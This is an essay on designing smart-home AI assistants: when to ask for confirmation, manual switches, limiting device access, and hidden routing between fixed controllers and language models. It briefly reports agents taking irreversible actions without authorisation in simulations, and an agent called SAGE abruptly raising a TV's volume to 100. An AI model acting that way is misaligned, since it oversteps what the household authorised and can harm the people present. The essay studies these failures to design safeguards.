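An assistant can often look something up instead of asking. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, compared four options: asking the user, searching for information, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. They score each option as

$$\text{chance of success} - \lambda \times \text{interaction cost} - \eta \times \text{chance of a critical error}$$

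where $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set how much the costs and errors matter. A critical error is an irreversible action without the necessary authorisation.

The researchers saved simulated tasks at 1,036 decision points, tried each permitted option from each point, and let the agent finish the task, which produced 3,115 outcomes. Critical errors occurred in 4.3% of the runs that began with a question and 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible action. Asking one question doesn't make the rest of a task safe, since the agent keeps acting after it gets the answer. The difference between the two rates isn't evidence that asking is riskier, because irreversible actions were possible at far fewer of the decision points.

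Liu and colleagues used the outcomes to train a small model that chooses among the options for another agent. The model raised one small agent's score on the same benchmark by up to 0.0575. A home assistant could use the same approach to check which of two lamps is on before interrupting anyone.

Users may be unable to predict when the assistant will ask for confirmation. Its estimate of $p$ changes with wording and context, so it may ask before switching on the oven on Monday but not on Tuesday. A fixed list of actions that always require confirmation, such as unlocking a door, is easier to learn. It will produce some unnecessary questions, and people who hear the same question every day may start agreeing out of habit.

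### A switch that always works, and a way back

A manual control lets people get the result they want without knowing how the model will interpret a request. It also reduces $L$ in the rule for asking, because switching the wrong lamp matters less when its switch is within reach. In an emergency, a button is better than a touchscreen, because drivers took longer to use touchscreens in Euro NCAP's tests.

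A manual control must work even when the assistant's software has failed. An ordinary wall switch does, because it cuts power to the lamp. But the assistant then can't turn the lamp back on until someone flips the switch, which surprises the next person who asks it to. A switch that signals the lamp directly avoids this problem, provided the lamp can respond without the assistant or an internet connection.

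Households can also block a language model's access to particular devices. Home Assistant lets them leave AI features off or exclude AI from anything they consider critical. According to its 2024 post on AI agents, the standard interface lets language models control devices and answer questions about them, but not create automations or manage devices. Users choose which devices the assistant can reach, so a misinterpreted request cannot unlock the front door if they have left it off the list.

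Letting users return to the old version, as Alexa+ did and Gemini for Home did not, matters most when an update breaks something important. Keeping two versions running costs the manufacturer money and leaves more software to secure. Compatible updates reduce the need to switch back.

Devices that learn from a household need a way to undo what they have learned. Trail's users can tell it to forget a preference or a device's nickname. AdaHome is instead designed to keep one exception from changing a routine. It gives a past choice about half as much weight after a week, and takes into account how often people have made similar choices. In a small simulation, it returned to the usual preference after a temporary change in 80% of cases, compared with 10% for a system that added past choices to the model's prompt. The same approach could have helped the man whose Nest made his daughter's visit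 part of its schedule, although AdaHome itself learns only whether to switch devices on or off, not what temperature to set.

### When the split becomes a hidden mode

Handling routine commands separately from other requests gives a household two controllers that share one microphone. If people can't tell which controller will handle a request, they have the same problem that pilots had with modes.

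A router that looks only at the recognised words always sends the same words down the same path, so it is not strictly a mode. Users may still be unable to tell which path a command will take. Someone who adds "it's dark in here" to a familiar command may not know that this sends it to a language model, which takes longer and might do more than switch on one light.

Short follow-up requests can also switch people from the deterministic controller to the language model. Home Assistant gives the example of someone who says "Add milk to my shopping list", which Assist handles, and then "Add rice", which the language model handles using a record of the first request. This is convenient, but the person did not choose to change controllers. As people shorten their requests over time, they may come to rely on the model more without noticing.

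#### Routers that depend on more than the words

The split becomes a hidden mode when the same request can take different paths. This can happen when the router is a language model, since its choice may change with sampling or an update. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) describes a home system whose language-model router sorts requests into immediate device control, management of the home system, rules that keep running, and everything else.

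An assistant that confuses a one-time request with a standing rule can cause lasting problems. Someone who says "turn on the heating when I get home" may mean tonight or every night. If the assistant creates a rule by mistake, the heating may keep coming on long after the person has forgotten the request.

*LocalIntent* (2026) makes a similar choice between ordinary requests and rules. If its router fails to return a valid answer, the software looks for time-related words. This backup skips the usual checks that the request is complete and that the home can carry it out, so it can choose a rule when the normal policy would not. The paper does not report the router's accuracy separately.

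AdaHome's router put 75.6% of 90 commands in the right category and misplaced about 22. The researchers concluded that the system was robust, because these mistakes mostly affected its speed, not whether its actions were correct. They also found that some mistakes changed whether the assistant asked for confirmation, which matters more to a household than their conclusion suggests. People who have learned that the assistant asks before acting on vague requests will rely on it to ask, and may speak less carefully.

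#### Showing the path or letting people choose it

A light or sound could show which path handled a request. As in the cockpit, a visual indicator helps only if people look at it, and they often speak to an assistant from across the room. The router also can't select a path until the user has spoken, so any indicator comes too late for the user to reword the request unless the assistant pauses before acting. The indicator could still help people learn which phrases take which path.

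Fixed phrases let people choose in advance which system handles a request. Google's users say "Hey Google" for ordinary commands and "Hey Google, let's chat" to start a conversation with the more advanced model. In Scriptorium, users bypass the router by naming an agent. A home assistant could reserve a word for stored commands. A request that began with this word would either match a stored command or fail, and would never go to the language model.

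This would bring back both the plain failures of template-based assistants and the burden of remembering exact phrases. If a conversation mode stays open, people can forget that they opened it, just as they can forget that the remote control is set to the wrong device.

Designers can also make it matter less whether fixed rules or a learned model handles a request. *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a robot that first tries to work out its destination using fixed rules. If the rules don't settle it, the robot uses a model that interprets images and language. Actions from both paths go through the same check. If a home assistant did this, the household could rely on one set of limits whichever path a request took. The two paths would still differ in speed and in how they interpreted vague wording.

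No study of the home systems in this section tested whether people could tell which path had handled a request, or whether an indicator helped. The closest evidence comes from IoTGPT's user study, in which participants noticed that the version with a full memory was faster. But they tried both versions in one session, so someone at home might not recognise when a single command came from memory. A direct test would be to ask people, before each request, what the device will do and whether it will ask first. Comparing their predictions with and without an indicator would show whether the indicator improved their mental models.

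### The case for accepting some unpredictability

A completely predictable assistant would have to reject many requests that people want to make. Trail handled 70.3% of the requests that stated only a goal, which is far from reliable, but a template-based assistant could not have acted on most of those requests unless somebody had written a matching sentence.

IoTGPT's user study shows the benefits of this flexibility. Fifteen participants set up automations with IoTGPT and with Samsung's SmartThings app, which required them to choose each device and action by hand. The hardest task took almost three times as long as the easiest with the app, but 28% longer with IoTGPT when its memory was empty. Participants also found IoTGPT less demanding to use. One said they would otherwise have to think hard about what "make it like a movie theater" meant. Another liked that it suggested settings they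 would not have thought of.

These participants had no exact expectation that the assistant could violate. When someone asks for a cosy room, a slightly different choice of lamps is hardly a failure, and it may be part of what they wanted. Each session lasted little more than an hour, so the study can't show whether they would still feel this way after months of use. The participants were also all aged 24 to 32.

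The strength of the argument depends on what happens when the model is wrong. Home Assistant's 2024 post describes an automation that asks a language model whether each new song is country music and skips it if so. If the model makes a mistake, the listener hears an unwanted song or misses a good one. In the IoTGPT study, an older agent, SAGE, suddenly raised the television's volume to 100 while a participant was using it. The researchers suggest a limit of perhaps 50, and the model could still choose any volume below that.

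The same approach could work for most vague requests. The assistant can decide how to make a room feel like a cinema, as long as fixed rules limit the volume and stop it from operating the locks. People would not know exactly which lamps will come on, but they could rely on those limits.
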